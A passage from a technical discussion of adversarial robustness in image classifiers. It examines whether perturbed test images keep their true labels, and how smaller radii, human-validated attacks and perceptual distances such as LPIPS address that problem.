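Some checks of label validity cover easier cases. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people labelled pictures from ten very distinct ImageNet classes behind geometric masks, and their average accuracy stayed above 93% at every difficulty level. But a geometric mask hides parts of a picture and probably does not suggest another class. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which 330 people judged whether pictures had been changed by up to 8/255.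 The survey tested whether changes were visible, not whether labels stayed valid, since a person may notice the noise on a picture of a horse and still see a horse, or see a dog without noticing the change.

### Two existence arguments, two classifiers

Separation and human vision are both used to argue that a robust, accurate classifier exists, but the classifiers in the two arguments give different answers on invalid images.

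The classifier in the theorem picks the class closest in pixel distance. If an attack of size 8/255 made an image of a horse look like a dog, and the measured gap of 54/255 held for the complete classes, the attacked image would be at most 8/255 from the horse class and at least 46/255 from the dog class. The classifier would therefore answer "horse". People would consider that answer wrong because they would see a dog, but the benchmark would count "horse" as right and "dog" as wrong.

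No classifier can satisfy both standards on such a picture. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that perfect robustness is impossible, and they point out that their estimate for people agrees with the plateau near 90% in their scaling laws. Their conclusion does not follow under the benchmark's own rule, because a classifier can score 100% by ignoring changes that people would notice. The invalid images limit only the score of a classifier that agrees with people. Such a classifier could score at most 97% if it made errors only on the roughly 280 deceptive images, and at most 93% if it also failed on all the ambiguous ones.

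The human argument therefore doesn't support the claim in Yang and colleagues' theorem. People score about 90% by the benchmark's rule, and probably less under an attack aimed at them. By the second requirement, people as a group are always right, but only by definition. The measured distances can't show that any other classifier meets that requirement, because they contain no information about the pictures between the classes.

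Invalid images account for only part of the gap between current networks and perfect robust accuracy. They make up 727 of the best network's 2,629 errors, or 28%. The other 1,902 errors, which amount to 19 percentage points of robust accuracy, are on images that people could still recognise.

Invalid images may also contribute to the trade-off during training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that looked like either a horse or a dog after the weaker attack they use in training. Adversarial training would teach the network to label it a horse as confidently as any other horse image. Addepalli and colleagues describe this conflict at 16/255, where an attacked frog can look partly like a deer. In their comparison, raising the training radius from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered the clean accuracy of standard adversarial training from 81.12% to 64.93%. Changed labels may cause part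 of this loss, but larger attacks are also harder to resist when the labels stay the same.

### Smaller radii

The simplest reply is to choose a radius small enough that no perturbation within it changes the class people see. The two requirements are then the same, and both existence arguments concern the same task. *SORA* (2026) lowers the radius to 3/255 for TissueMNIST, a set of greyscale tissue images, to avoid changing true labels. For its other datasets, including CIFAR-10, it keeps 8/255 because earlier work used that value.

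A single radius is unlikely to suit every image. Addepalli and colleagues relate the existence of label-changing attacks to an image's contrast. A faint object in a dim photograph takes less change to erase than a black digit on white paper. Tramèr and colleagues define each image's limit as the size of the smallest change that gives it another label. A radius below the smallest of these limits would preserve every image's label, but a classifier robust only within that radius could still fail under larger changes that people barely notice.

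This difficulty comes from measuring changes by pixel distance. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, changing the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch plainly visible. At that radius, a classifier will either change its prediction for some images whose correct label is unchanged or keep its prediction for some whose correct label has changed.

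### Attacks restricted to valid images

Another response is to keep the perturbation radius but exclude the images that people no longer recognise. Bartoldson and colleagues removed their 727 invalid images from the test set, which raised their network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human robust accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%. This correction favours their network because it misclassified all 727 images. An attack on a different network would produce different images, which people would also have to judge.

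Addepalli and colleagues built the distinction into training. Beyond about 12/255 their method alternates between two kinds of attacked image:

- For images that should keep their label, the attack also tries to keep the altered picture perceptually similar to the original, and the network learns to give both the same answer.
- For images that may have changed their label, the network learns a mixture of its answers for the original and for a more strongly altered version.

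The method has no human labels for the second group, so it uses the network's predictions instead. These are a weak substitute, since robust networks agreed with individual people less often than people agreed with each other in an experiment by Reznik and colleagues.

Asking people is more reliable but expensive. *SCOOTER* (2025) proposes a procedure for doing this with attacks that have no pixel limit, such as changing an object's colour, because only people can confirm that such changes go unnoticed. It reviews earlier human checks of these attacks and reports that none gave statistically significant results.

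### Perceptual distances

A third reply is to replace ℓ∞ with a distance that follows human judgement. The most common is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which compares a network's internal responses to two images and matches people's judgements of similarity fairly well. Addepalli and colleagues found that LPIPS distinguished valid attacks from invalid ones at large radii when it used an adversarially trained network, but not when it used an ordinary one.

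Classifiers can also have robustness guarantees in a perceptual distance such as LPIPS. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) cites a CIFAR-10 classifier that uses LPIPS to compare images with stored examples. It has 80.3% clean accuracy and 40.5% certified robust accuracy for changes within a set LPIPS distance, compared with 71.6% and at most 9.8% for an adversarially trained network. The guarantee is useful only to the extent that LPIPS matches human judgement.

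Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with people if every image is closer to all images with its own label than to any image with another label. They proved that finding such a distance is as hard as the classification task itself. Given an aligned distance, one stored example per class is enough to classify every image correctly, by choosing the label of the closest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier can be used to define an aligned distance that is 0 between images with the same label and 1 between all others.

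The second half of the proof uses a distance that separates the classes by definition, whatever the pictures look like, so measuring the gap in that distance would provide no evidence that a robust classifier exists. The measurements of Yang and colleagues are informative because ℓ∞ distance doesn't depend on the labels, but for the same reason it cannot show where people's labels change.
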